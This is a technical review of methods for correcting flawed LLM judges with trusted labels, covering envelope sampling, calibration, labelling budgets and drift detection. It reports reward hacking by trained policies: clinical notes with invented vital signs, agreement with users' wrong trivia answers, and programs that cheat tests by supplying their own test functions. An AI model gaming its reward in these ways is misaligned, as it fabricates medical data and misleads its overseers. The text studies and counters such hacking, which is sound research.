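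The number of labels needed also depends on how many good outputs there are. The envelope raises the probability of rare outputs whether they are good or bad, so some labels go to outputs that the judge already scores correctly. In simulations with four bad outputs that the judge overrated by different amounts, the envelope removed over 90% of the regret within 16 labels when there was one good output, 32 when there were five, and 64 when there were thirteen.

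A language model can write far too many different texts for anyone to correct the judge's score on each one, so a label is useful only if it changes how the judge scores other outputs with the same fault.

### Eight labelled clinical notes

The clinical experiment corrects the judge by rewriting its rubric, so one label can affect many notes. The policy, Qwen3-4B, writes notes from transcripts of doctor-patient conversations. The judge, Qwen3-8B, scores how completely each note documents nine elements, including vital signs such as blood pressure and heart rate. GPT-5.6 Terra, a stronger model, stands in for physicians and supplies the trusted scores. It rates each note's quality from 0 to 1 and counts invented measurements.

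In one transcript, the doctor says only that the vital signs look completely normal. The policy trained on the uncorrected judge wrote a note with a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and several other figures. The judge scored the note 18 out of 18. GPT-5.6 Terra gave it 0.5 for quality and counted six invented values.

Each corrected judge was based on eight labelled notes from either the untrained policy or the envelope. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read the notes, the transcripts, both sets of scores and GPT-5.6 Terra's written reasons, then rewrote the rubric. The researchers trained a policy on each corrected judge with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse outputs. The pairs came from a fixed pool of 256 notes by the untrained policy. They repeated the whole procedure with three random seeds and tested 192 notes per condition.

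| Updates | Three or more invented vital signs: ordinary sampling | Envelope | Quality: ordinary sampling | Envelope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (untrained) | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.651 | 0.651 |
| 32 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.663 | 0.659 |
| 64 | 15.1% | 2.1% | 0.589 | 0.666 |
| 128 | 19.8% | 1.0% | 0.563 | 0.658 |

At 128 updates, the difference in quality was 0.095 (95% interval 0.049 to 0.150). The difference in invented vital signs was 18.8 points, but the interval was wide (4.7 to 40.6). One seed accounted for 26 of the 38 bad notes under ordinary sampling. The other two seeds still had a bad-note rate of about 9%, far above the untrained policy's.

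Envelope sampling prevented a loss of quality but produced almost no gain over the untrained policy (0.658 against 0.651). The original judge's completeness score rose from 0.830 to 0.852, so training had an effect, but it barely raised the stronger model's score.

The rewritten rubrics show how the labels made a difference. The published rubric from ordinary sampling warns against inventing vital signs, but it only caps the score for an unsupported claim at 1 out of 2, and it gives 0 when no vital signs are available. A note with invented figures could therefore outscore an honest one. The published envelope rubric gives 0 for any invented set of figures. In this case, the ordinary sample had exposed a version of the problem, but the resulting penalty was too weak to remove the incentive to invent figures.

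An earlier version of the experiment gave similar results. It used one seed and older Qwen models, and Claude Opus 4.8 supplied the trusted scores. The share of notes with three or more invented vital signs was 0.8% before training, 17.4% after training with ordinary sampling and 0.2% after training with envelope sampling.

In both versions, a language model supplied the labels and graded the final notes. Any fault the model overlooks would be missing from both the labels and the test results. Its count of invented figures is probably more reliable than its quality rating, since anyone can check a figure against the transcript, but the researchers report no such check by physicians.

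### What the theory guarantees for the notes

A developer usually can't verify that the true reward is close to the judge's reward, because that would require trusted scores for unlabelled outputs. In the clinical experiment, the researchers set M to 1 and S to at least 2, so the assumption holds automatically. Because both rewards lie between 0 and 1, their difference can't have a standard deviation above 1 or a range above 2.

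Limits this wide make the guarantee useless. The researchers set S so that rejection sampling would keep about 80% of the notes, and used a β of 0.1 in the envelope formula. The share kept equals exp(−S/β) × Z, so Z is at least 0.8 × exp(20), or about 390 million. The bound on regret is then far larger than any regret possible on this scale, unless the corrected judge is nearly perfect. The theory explains why these notes are worth labelling, but the only evidence that eight are enough is experimental.

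### Wrong answers that please the user

In a second experiment, Qwen3.8-27B answers trivia questions after the user suggests a wrong answer. It can choose only between the correct answer and the user's, and the judge has instructions to reward agreement with the user. The trusted scores come from verified answers rather than a language model. To avoid imperfect training, the researchers calculate the trained policy exactly from the formula, with a KL weight of 0.25.

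The untrained policy gives the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. Optimising against the uncorrected judge raises this to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels drawn from the untrained policy still leaves the error above 33%, because 97% of those labels go to correct answers. The envelope selects wrong answers half the time, and 256 labels chosen this way reduce the error to 2.1%.

The 58 questions have 116 possible answers in total. Drawing all of them at least once takes over 14,000 samples from the untrained policy and about 450 from the envelope. But a developer wouldn't pay to label the same answer twice, so the envelope reduces labeling costs by less than it reduces the number of samples. If each answer is labeled only once, the error after 58 labels is 36.9% with ordinary sampling and 19.4% with the envelope. After all 116 labels, both methods give the same policy, with an error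 of 0.06%.

Here too, each label corrects only the answer it belongs to. The number of labels needed grew in proportion to the number of questions, as the simplified model predicts.

### Labelling the judge-optimised policy directly

Rejection sampling starts with outputs from a policy trained on the uncorrected judge. A developer could skip the rejection step and label those outputs directly. An appendix to *How to post-train on a surrogate* tests this on the clinical notes, after 64 updates.

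| Source of the eight labelled notes | Quality | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Unsupported claims per note |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained policy | 0.589 | 29 of 192 | 6.72 |
| Judge-optimised policy | 0.680 | 1 of 192 | 3.56 |
| Envelope | 0.666 | 4 of 192 | 4.62 |

The simpler method did at least as well. The difference in quality was within the margin of error, but the envelope's policy made 1.06 more unsupported claims per note than the simpler method's policy, with an interval of 0.28 to 2.03. The two methods had 17 of their 24 chosen notes in common because the rejection step discarded so few. Nearly all the benefit in this test therefore came from looking at what the judge's own policy writes.

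On the trivia questions, the envelope did somewhat better, with an error of 2.1% after 256 labels, compared with 4.8% for samples from the judge-optimised policy.

Envelope sampling has a clear advantage when a judge makes several errors of different sizes. In one simulation, the judge gave four bad outputs scores of 8, 5, 3 and 1.5. With a β of 0.5, a lead of 3 points makes the top output about 400 times as likely as the next if they start out equally common. The judge-optimised policy therefore writes almost nothing else, and labelling its outputs corrects only that error. After 64 labels, regret was above 3.4 with this approach, compared with 4.0 for an uncorrected judge. With envelope sampling, it fell below 0.2. The developer could instead correct the top error, retrain and find the next one, but each round takes another training run.

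Judge-optimised samples can also miss good outputs that the judge underrates, because training moves the policy away from them. A random sample from the untrained policy would reveal this error, and the envelope is also designed to include such outputs. The clinical and trivia experiments both involve overrated outputs, so they don't test this case.

### Labelling where the judge is uncertain

Envelope sampling uses the judge's scores but not its confidence in them. A more familiar approach is to label the outputs whose scores are most uncertain. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) does this during training. A fast 8-billion-parameter judge compares two responses and also returns an uncertainty value. If that value is above a threshold, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 makes the comparison instead. Its pairwise preferences are used directly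 in the reward, without retraining the fast judge.

A judge can be unsure because people disagree about which of two responses is better, or because the responses are unlike anything in its training data. A stronger judge can't settle the disagreement, but it may help with unfamiliar responses. Xu and colleagues therefore use the judge's internal representation of a pair to measure how far the pair is from the training data, and ignore how close the predicted vote is. They use a pairwise judge because Bradley-Terry scores are defined only up to an added constant, which would make the uncertainty of a single score hard to interpret.

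The next table shows accuracy on two benchmarks when DeepSeek-R1 judges some of the pairs.

| Benchmark | Share sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RewardBench | 9% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 43% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RM-Bench | 11% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44% | 81.9% | 77.1% |

The fast judge alone scored 87.3% on RewardBench, and DeepSeek-R1 alone scored 92.3%. Sending the most uncertain 43% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 gained 4.3 points of that 5-point gap, while sending the same number at random gained 1.8. The uncertain pairs also took DeepSeek-R1 longer to judge, which offsets a little of the saving from sending it fewer pairs.

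The effect on trained policies is smaller. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended instructions, the policy trained with the fast judge alone won 28.1% of comparisons. Sending about 18% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised this to 29.8% when the pairs were uncertain and 28.5% when they were random. Xu and colleagues give no margins of error, but random selection with fewer calls to DeepSeek-R1 scored 26.5%, below the fast judge alone, which suggests that differences of a point or two may be noise. The uncertain pairs also required a large number of calls, 21,363.

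### Confident errors

Labelling only the outputs a judge is least certain about leaves its confident errors uncorrected. On RM-Bench's hard items, where style favours the worse response, the fast judge is right 44.9% of the time. Accuracy on these items rises to 65.3% when the most uncertain 44% of all the benchmark's pairs are sent to DeepSeek-R1, and to 78.9% when every pair is sent. The 13.6-point difference comes from pairs that were not sent because the fast judge was confident about them.

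The clinical judge's error may be of this kind. A note with invented vital signs looks much like a good note, so distance from the training data might not mark it as unusual.

Labelling the outputs on which several judges disagree can miss mistakes that all the judges share. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) examined five ways of exploiting groups of reward models and found that every member of a group rewarded them. According to the paper, such groups estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad outputs but underestimate it far from their training data, where the members can all make the same mistake. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which choosing outputs by disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random for language reward models.

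None of these studies compared envelope sampling with selection by uncertainty on the same judge and budget. The two methods are meant to find different errors, so a developer could divide the labels between them, using some on outputs with high uncertainty and the rest on high-scoring outputs from a judge-optimised policy, regardless of the judge's confidence in those scores.

### Labelling where an error changes the update most

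A developer who labels outputs during GRPO training can also use the advantages to decide which outputs are worth labeling. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies training that uses the policy's most common answer to a problem as the answer key. It measures the value of a true label by how much the label would change the group's advantages.

A true label can be among the most valuable even when most of the answers agree. Suppose six of eight answers agree on a wrong result and the other two are correct. Treating the majority answer as correct gives the six wrong answers advantages of 0.58 and the two correct ones −1.73. The true label changes these to −0.58 and 1.73, which reverses every update. The distance between the two lists of advantages is 5.66. If the other two answers were also wrong, the true label would make every advantage zero, and the distance would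 be only 2.83.

In preliminary tests, Wang and colleagues got the best results when they used this distance to choose which problems to label. Training still collapsed when they chose at random or by how the policy's answers were distributed. Computing the distance requires the true label, so in practice they train a small classifier to predict it. With true labels for 20% of the problems, this approach consistently beat training on the majority answer alone.

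In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to programs that cheat. The first check is an automatic test that takes little compute, but the policy has learned to pass it by cheating, for instance by supplying its own test function. The trusted label comes from a full test suite, which they run on a third of the programs that pass the first check. They start with the groups in which the fewest programs passed, because a cheating program gets the largest advantage when few others in its group pass. In a group of 16, a lone passing program gets an advantage of 3.75, compared with 0.97 for each program when eight pass.

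About a quarter of the programs were cheats at the start. Labelling the groups with the fewest passes brought that share close to zero within about ten steps for all three seeds. Labelling random groups under the same budget rule used about twice as many labels, and between 36% and 52% of the programs were cheats late in training.

Choosing which groups to label helped only when detected cheats received a strong penalty. A program that passes earns 3.5 points and one that fails earns 0.5. If every passing program in a group is a cheat and is marked down to 0.5, all the rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from that group. Li and colleagues instead give detected cheats −2.5, which reverses the update. When they used 0.5, labelling the groups with the fewest passes worked no better than labelling random groups.

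## How many labels a correction needs, and what they save

The number of labels needed depends on what the labels are used for. In the clinical experiment, eight labelled notes were enough to rewrite a rubric, while Fang and colleagues' reward models still had up to 8,000 anchors after half were removed. Fitting a correction to the scores of an unchanged judge takes a number between these two, and two experiments measure how the error shrinks as labels are added.

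Both experiments estimate how good a set of outputs is, and neither trains a policy. Their findings on how precisely a given number of labels determines a correction also apply to training. So does their method of checking the correction on a new policy, since each stage of a training run produces one. The gains in accuracy transfer less well, because much of the improvement is in the average level of the scores, which GRPO subtracts. The earlier cases provide only weak evidence of how extra labels affect a policy. Wolf and colleagues' pooled labels did better than a smaller sample, and the trivia experiment measured the effect of extra labels on a policy that was calculated rather than trained.

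### Fitting a curve that never falls

The first experiment corrects the judge with isotonic regression, which TrustRoboReward used to bring scores into line with comparisons. Here it fits a curve from the judge's scores to the trusted scores. The curve can take any shape as long as it never falls, and it minimises the squared error on the labelled outputs. Suppose there are five labelled outputs.

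| Judge's score | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted score | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Corrected score | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The three middle trusted scores fall instead of rising, so the procedure replaces each with their average, 0.4. A new output that the judge scores at 0.85 lies halfway between the last two points, so its corrected score is 0.65.

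The corrected scores have the same mean as the trusted ones, 0.46, while the judge's own mean was 0.70. Matching the trusted mean makes the method attractive for evaluation, but in training the flat stretch is a drawback because it creates ties. If the four outputs in a GRPO group score 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8, the correction gives all of them 0.4. With so few labels, the flat stretch could easily be an accident. Platt scaling avoids these ties because its curve always rises.

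A second version of the correction also uses response length as an input. It fits a smooth function of the judge's score and the length, then applies isotonic regression to the result. Like the other corrections with an extra input, it can change which of two outputs ranks higher.

### Five policies and 4,961 prompts

The researchers took 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models, and had five policies answer each one. The base policy was Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. The other four were a copy with a different random seed, the same model with an unusual system prompt, a model with 405 billion parameters, and the base model instructed to confuse and mislead the user. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and the trusted scores came from GPT-5, a stronger model, rather than from people.

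The experiment varied the number of prompts from 500 to about 5,000 and the share of trusted labels from 5% to 100%, with 50 random seeds for each combination. The table gives averages over all these runs, and the error row leaves out the misleading policy.

| | Raw judge | Isotonic | Isotonic with length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs of policies in the right order | 90.9% | 91.8% | 94.4% |
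| Error in a policy's average score (scale 0 to 1) | 0.083 | 0.022 | 0.026 |

The labels improved the level of the scores much more than the ranking of the policies. The plain correction cut the error by almost three quarters but added only 0.9 points of ranking accuracy, and most of the remaining gain came from length. The ten pairs of policies differ a lot in difficulty. Four include the misleading policy, and another pairs the base policy with its own copy.

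The effect on confidence intervals was even larger. A 95% interval should contain the true average 95% of the time, but the intervals computed from raw scores never contained it. With thousands of outputs, these intervals are very narrow, and the judge's bias centers them on the wrong value. Even after correction, intervals that treated the fitted curve as exact contained the true average only 15% to 52% of the time, because a curve fitted to a few dozen labels is uncertain.

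Two changes brought coverage to about 95%. The researchers refitted the curve on 2,000 resampled versions of the data and widened the interval to include the curve's uncertainty. They also adjusted the estimate by the average error on the labelled outputs, measured using curves fitted without those outputs. For example, if the corrected scores average 0.70 but the trusted scores are on average 0.02 lower than those curves predict, the estimate becomes 0.68. A developer who plots the gap between reward and true quality during training needs the same precautions.

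Generating new responses was also worthwhile. When the researchers instead reused the base policy's old responses with importance weighting, they ordered only 47% of pairs correctly, no better than guessing. The weighting could not make up for responses that the base policy rarely writes, and refitting a judge on old labels has the same weakness.

### Scores use labels better than verdicts do

A judge that only passes or fails each output needs a different correction. If it passes a share t of the good outputs, a share f of the bad ones and a share p of all outputs, the share of good outputs is (p − f) / (t − f). With t at 0.80, f at 0.39 and p at 0.60, the share is 0.21 / 0.41, or about 0.51. Dividing by 0.41 magnifies errors, so an error of 0.02 in p moves the estimate by about 0.05.

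In a separate test on 9,999 pairs of Arena responses, the pass-or-fail method gave intervals about nine times as wide as the continuous correction did with the same labels. But it was more accurate when the labelled data contained too many positive cases. With 70% positive cases in the labelled data and about 51% in the test data, the continuous correction overestimated the share of positives by 0.14, while the pass-or-fail method's average error stayed below 0.01. Too many good outputs in the labelled set also caused the problem with Agnihotri and Kapoor's frozen correction on hard maths problems. A developer who can't match the labelled set to the policy's current success rate might therefore prefer the pass-or-fail method, despite its wider intervals.

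### Checking the correction on each policy

A correction fitted to one policy can fail on another, so the researchers label about 50 to 200 outputs from each new policy. They subtract the corrected score from the trusted score for each output and test whether the average difference is zero. Three of the four other policies passed, but the misleading one failed, with corrected scores 0.31 too high. The same check revealed a subtler problem in an experiment on short Python programs, where unit tests supplied the trusted labels. The judge, GPT-4o mini, overrated its own programs by 0.065.

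A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, 50 labels give their average to within about 0.055, and 200 labels to within 0.028. A policy can therefore pass with 50 labels when its scores are several points too high on a 100-point scale. The check also misses errors that cancel in the average. The researchers suggest repeating the check within each tenth of the score range, which takes more labels.

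Another rule covers judge scores outside the labelled range. In the five-point example, the highest labelled judge score is 0.9 and the curve is flat beyond it, so outputs scored 0.92 and 0.99 both get 0.9. If more than 5% of a new policy's outputs fall outside the labelled range and the curve is flat at that end, the researchers withhold the estimate of the policy's level and report only its rank and the limits the level must lie within. On a scale from 0 to 1, 5% of the outputs can shift the average by at most 0.05.

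Reinforcement learning would often trigger this rule, since it pushes the judge's scores upward. The flat end would also change the training. Once every output in a group scored above the highest labelled score, they would all get the same reward. The policy would stop learning from that group, but it would also no longer be rewarded for raising its scores into a range that nobody had checked.

### How fast the error falls

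The programming experiment shows most clearly how much labels help. The researchers fitted the correction to labelled programs from one policy and measured the error for two other policies that had passed the check.

| Labels | 0 | 49 | 97 | 244 | 487 | 974 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error in the estimated pass rate | 0.048 | 0.039 | 0.033 | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.008 |

Increasing the number of labels from 49 to 974, about twenty times as many, cut the error by a factor of 4.9. That is close to the square root of 20, so halving the error takes about four times as many labels. Fifty labels removed less than a fifth of the raw judge's error here, but small samples removed a much larger share on the Arena prompts, where the judge's bias was larger.

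### A budget

The published costs of the Arena experiment date from November 2025. Scoring all 25,000 responses (5,000 prompts, five policies) cost $55 with GPT-5, or 0.22 cents each, and $3.50 with the judge, or 0.014 cents each. The table's second cost column is for a human expert at a hypothetical $5 per label.

| Purchase | Trusted labels | Cost with GPT-5 labels | Cost with $5 labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
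| Judge only | 0 | $3.50 | $3.50 |
| Judge and a labelled slice | 250 | $4.05 | $1,253.50 |
| The same, and 200 labels to check each other policy | 1,050 | $5.81 | $5,253.50 |
| Label everything | 25,000 | $55.00 | $125,000 |

The judge alone ranks the policies fairly well but gives no usable estimate of their absolute scores. Adding the small labelled slice corrects those estimates and makes the intervals reflect the actual uncertainty. If the correction also uses response length, the ranking improves too. The extra checks can reveal a policy for which the correction fails. Labelling every response removes the dependence on the judge, but the results still depend on which prompts were sampled.

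The researchers claim a 14-fold saving, which is $55 divided by $4.05. At that price, 99% of the pairs were in the right order, compared with an average of 94% across all the settings. The 14-fold figure assumes that 250 labels from one policy are used for all five, and it leaves out the cost of checking the other four. Adding 200 labels to check each of those reduces the saving to about 9-fold. When experts supply the labels, the checks reduce it from about 100-fold to 24-fold, and the judge's price then hardly affects the saving.

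The same experiment suggests how to divide a budget. If n responses have judge scores and m of them have trusted labels, the variance of the estimated average is roughly A/n + B/m, where A comes from the variation between responses and B from the uncertainty of the fitted curve. For a fixed total cost, the variance is lowest when

m/n = √(judge price / label price) × √(B/A)

With 1,000 responses and 50 labels, uncertainty in the fitted curve accounted for about 90% of the variance, so B/A is about 0.45. GPT-5 labels cost 16 times as much as the judge's scores, so the best share to label is √(1/16) × √0.45, or about 17%. Labeling only 5%, as in the 14-fold saving, is cheap, but labeling 17% would give a more precise estimate for the same money. At $5 per label, the best share drops to about 0.35%, but labels still take 99% of the budget.

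Label costs matter more for small training runs than for large ones. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Thomson* that the final training run of their larger language model, an adaptation of a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model, cost less than $450,000 in GPU time. At the invented price of $5 per label, the 1,024 labels in Agnihotri and Kapoor's correction would cost $5,120, or about 1% of the cost of such a run. The same labels could easily cost more than the computing for a small run.

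### A straight line or a flexible curve

How much additional labels help also depends on how flexible the correction is. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) compares a straight line with a small neural network, each fitted to 100 or 1,500 anchors.

The linear method assumes that the trusted score is α + β × (judge's score), plus random variation. Its prior puts α near 0 and β near 1, which would leave the scores almost unchanged, and the anchors are used to update that prior. This gives a range of plausible lines, so each corrected score comes with an interval. With 100 anchors, the average values were 1.10 for α and 0.86 for β, which turns a judge's score of 3 into 3.68. A hierarchical version estimates the lines for several rubrics together, so that data from the others can inform the estimate for a new rubric with only five anchors, but Morandi tests only one rubric.

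The flexible method treats the correction as gradual movement. A score x starts at the judge's value at time 0 and follows

dx/dt = f(x, t)

until time 1, when its position is the corrected score. Here f is a small neural network that sets the speed and direction of movement at each point. If f equals 0.7 everywhere, every score rises by 0.7. If f differs between low and high scores, the correction can stretch one part of the scale and squeeze another. Training adjusts f to minimise the squared distance between the corrected and trusted scores. This kind of model is a continuous flow.

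Morandi used 1,700 responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 had rated each response from 1 to 5, and kept 200 for testing. GPT-4's ratings served as the trusted scores. Morandi simulated the judge with a formula that lowered and distorted each trusted score, added noise, and gave some verbose answers a bonus.

| Correction | Anchors | Error in the average | Typical error per response | Correlation | Difference in distribution (KL) |
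| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0.71 | 0.738 | 0.896 | 0.156 |
| Linear | 100 | 0.04 | 0.356 | 0.896 | 0.031 |
| Linear | 1,500 | 0.04 | 0.359 | 0.896 | 0.037 |
| Flow | 100 | 0.08 | 0.340 | 0.917 | 0.058 |
| Flow | 1,500 | 0.04 | 0.320 | 0.922 | 0.026 |

The first 100 anchors provide almost all the benefit, roughly halving the typical error per response with either method. Another 1,400 do not improve the line and improve the flow by 0.02 points on a five-point scale. At $5 per label, the first 100 would cost $500 and the next 1,400 would cost $7,000.

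Morandi recommends the line for small anchor sets because it reproduced the distribution of trusted scores better with 100 anchors. But the flow already had the lower error per response at that size, and the line's advantage in matching the distribution may be luck. Over 50 random seeds, the line's KL divergence with 100 anchors averaged 0.060, about the same as the flow's 0.058 in its only run. The repeated runs do confirm that the line stops improving, since its average error was 0.387 with 100 anchors and 0.384 with 1,500.

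### Why flexibility needs data

A straight line has only two numbers to estimate, and every anchor helps with both. For a flexible curve, each bend must be estimated from anchors with similar scores. In this experiment, the part of the distortion that no line can fit is at most about 0.18 points, while individual trusted scores vary around the line by about 0.47. If 100 anchors are divided evenly among 20 parts of the scale, each part has five, and their average is uncertain by 0.47 / √5, or 0.21, which is larger than the bend. With 1,500 anchors, each part has 75 and the uncertainty drops to 0.05, which is small enough to detect the bend. The flow does better than this rough calculation suggests because it applies similar corrections to neighbouring scores, but Morandi still estimates that a flow needs about ten times as many anchors as a line.

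The comparison probably favours the flow, since the artificial judge has a curved distortion chosen so that a straight line would fail to correct it. Morandi expects the flow's advantage to grow with real judges, whose biases are more complicated. That seems doubtful for a bias toward long answers, because the flow's only input is the judge's score. If a long weak answer and a short good one both score 4, the flow gives them the same corrected score, however many anchors it has.

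The flow also keeps the judge's ranking. Two scores that start at different points can never meet, because the equation allows only one path through any point. The higher score therefore stays higher, apart from small random variations that the method introduces to estimate its uncertainty. The flow's better correlation comes from changing the spacing between scores. In GRPO, the line would change nothing, and the flow would change the relative size of the updates but keep the outputs in the same order.

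### Noise that anchors can't remove

Suppose the true quality of outputs for one prompt has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the judge's repeated scores for the same output have a standard deviation of 1 point. If both follow normal distributions, scoring two outputs once each puts them in the right order only 65% of the time.

Anchors show how unreliable these scores are, but they can't restore the missing information. With unlimited labels, the best line has a slope of 0.25 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.2, so a response that the judge scores 2 points above average gets a corrected score only 0.4 above. This is the best estimate for a single response, but the corrected scores still rank two responses correctly only 65% of the time. Morandi recommends investigating the judge's prompt instead of fitting more corrections if the slope, β, is probably below about 0.3.

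Averaging more judge calls reduces random variation in the scores, which adding more anchors does not do. With four independent scores per output, the noise drops to 0.5 points and the order is right 75% of the time. With sixteen, the order is right 85% of the time. Lail and Markham's large gain from averaging eight calls fits this pattern.

Averaging repeated calls reduces only the errors that change from call to call. If half of the variance in the example comes from mistakes that the judge repeats every time it reads the same output, averaging even unlimited calls orders the pair correctly only 70% of the time. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) likewise finds that juries of repeated samples add little when their errors are correlated.

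A developer should measure a judge's noise separately from its agreement with trusted scores. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, 2026) evaluates agreement, consistency and bias as distinct properties of a judge. Measuring noise takes no trusted scores. The developer has the judge score several outputs to the same prompt a few times each, then compares the variation within each output's scores with the variation between the outputs' averages. If the first is much larger, the developer should spend money on more judge calls or a better judge before spending it on trusted scores. If repeated scores hardly vary, the judge may still be consistently wrong, and only trusted scores can show that.

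## Fixed labelled items that reveal a change in the judge

When the average score of a system's outputs falls from one week to the next, the system may have got worse or the judge may have become harsher. Many developers call their judge through a provider's API, and the provider can change the model without changing its name. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) queried 189 API endpoints every hour for over four months. The 14 endpoints they tracked at one provider, Fireworks, changed nine times in total, or about 2.2 times per endpoint per year. The method can detect a single step of fine-tuning, so some of those changes may have been too small to affect a judge's scores.

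A new version of a judge can also score very differently. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) had two versions of Claude Opus review the same 183 conference submissions. The share of papers on the accept side was 52 percentage points lower with the later version, and no paper moved up. When Guo ran each version twice on a smaller sample, only one paper changed sides between runs. On a chart of the acceptance rate, the switch to the later version would have looked like a collapse in quality, although the papers were identical.

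### Rescoring the same items

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses a fixed anchor set to separate the two explanations. In the main setup, a strong judge scores about 30% of a system's outputs, and an alarm sounds if the judge's scores for any type of output fall below their usual level. A cheaper model scores every output to make the estimate more precise.

Before monitoring starts, the developer sets aside 200 items with human ratings, called anchors. After every five outputs from the system, the current judge rescores one anchor chosen at random. The system never alters the anchors, so if their scores shift, the judge must have changed.

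With all scores on a scale from 0 to 1, let y be the judge's score for an anchor and h its human rating. The test uses

g = (y − h + 1) / 2

which puts the difference on a scale from 0 to 1. The baseline q is the average of g over all the anchors under the original judge. If that judge scores 0.10 above the human ratings on average, q is 0.55. A judge that was always generous therefore doesn't set off the alarm.

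A developer could detect a change in the judge without human ratings, using unlabelled items and the original judge's stored scores. Because h stays the same, the average change in g is just half the average change in the judge's scores. The ratings are still useful because subtracting h can reduce noise by removing differences in quality between anchors, and because they show which version of the judge agrees better with people.

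### Betting against an unchanged judge

The test works like a series of bets that the judge has become harsher. It starts with 1 unit of money and multiplies it after each rescoring by

e = 1 + λ × (q − g)

The size of the bet, λ, is fixed before the score arrives and is small enough that e can't be negative. If the judge hasn't changed, g averages q, so e averages 1 and the bets make no money on average. If the judge has become harsher, g tends to fall below q and the money grows. A second series of bets, with g − q in place of q − g, detects a more lenient judge.

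Here are five invented rescorings after a judge with a baseline of 0.55 has become harsher. The bet is 2 each time.

| Human rating | Judge's score | g | Multiplier | Money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 1.35 | 1.49 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.85 | 1.26 |
| 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 1.35 | 1.70 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 1.35 | 2.30 |

If the money kept growing at this average rate, it would reach 100 after about 28 rescorings, or 140 outputs. Li's test also keeps adjusting λ based on earlier rescorings.

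In a fair game that starts with 1 unit, the chance of ever reaching 100 is at most 1%. If it were higher, a gambler who stopped on reaching 100 would end with more than 1 unit on average, so the game wouldn't be fair. This limit, called Ville's inequality, covers the whole sequence, so the developer can check after every score without raising the risk of a false alarm. Li's judge scores five qualities, and each needs a bet in both directions. That makes ten bets with a 1% risk each, so the total risk is at most 10%.

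An ordinary significance test controls false alarms only for a single planned check. When Li repeated a test at the 5% level after every rescoring, it raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing changed, compared with 3% for the betting test.

### Deciding what changed

If the anchor alarm sounds before the main alarm, or within a set number of outputs after it (the guard window), the verdict is that the judge changed. If the main alarm sounds and the anchor alarm does not sound by the end of the window, the verdict is that the system got worse. When both the judge and the system have changed, the verdict is still that the judge changed, so a real decline in the system can go unreported until the developer has recalibrated the judge.

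Li tested the method by replaying stored scores from Gemini 3.1 Pro for two public datasets, one of assistant responses and one of summaries. Each condition had 60 streams of 1,200 outputs, with the change after the first 300. One change replaced the judge with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which is more lenient. This is a swap between two different models, although Li calls it a silent version update. Another change gave the original judge a stricter prompt, and a third artificially lowered its scores.

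| Change in the judge | Detected, responses | Median delay in outputs | Detected, summaries | Median delay in outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More lenient model | 97% | 498 | 83% | 555 |
| Stricter prompt | 97% | 370 | 100% | 205 |
| Artificial drop of 0.25 | 97% | 120 | 100% | 140 |

Elsewhere, Li reports 60 detections out of 60 for the lenient model on responses. The lower figure here probably excludes two runs in which the alarm came before the change.

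The stricter prompt is the better test of the verdicts because the main alarm responds only to falling scores, so a more lenient judge can't set it off. Li ran 120 streams per dataset with the stricter prompt, half of which also included a real decline in the system. With a guard window of 50 outputs, the rule wrongly identified the system as the cause in 29 of the 120 response streams and 5 of the 120 summary streams. With a window of 300, these counts fell to 10 and 0. When only the system declined, the rule identified this in 41 of 60 response streams and 56 of 60 summary streams. In most of the response streams it missed, no alarm sounded.

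### More judge calls or a longer delay

Li also varied how often the judge rescored an anchor, using 200 anchors and the stricter prompt. These delays come from 30 streams per setting, so they differ slightly from those above.

| Outputs per rescoring | Extra judge calls per 1,000 outputs | Median delay, responses | Median delay, summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 50 | 830 | 640 |
| 10 | 100 | 695 | 330 |
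| 5 | 200 | 430 | 202 |

On summaries, detection took 32 to 40 rescorings at every rate, so halving the rate of judge calls roughly doubles the delay. The pattern is weaker on responses, probably because the streams end 900 outputs after the change, which cuts off the longest delays. At Li's price of 0.156 cents per call, the fastest schedule costs about 31 cents per 1,000 outputs.

Slow rescoring also leads to wrong verdicts. In a test on 60 response streams, only the judge had changed, this time by the artificial drop. The rule wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 streams with 50 anchors and one rescoring per 20 outputs, and in none with 200 anchors and one rescoring per five outputs.

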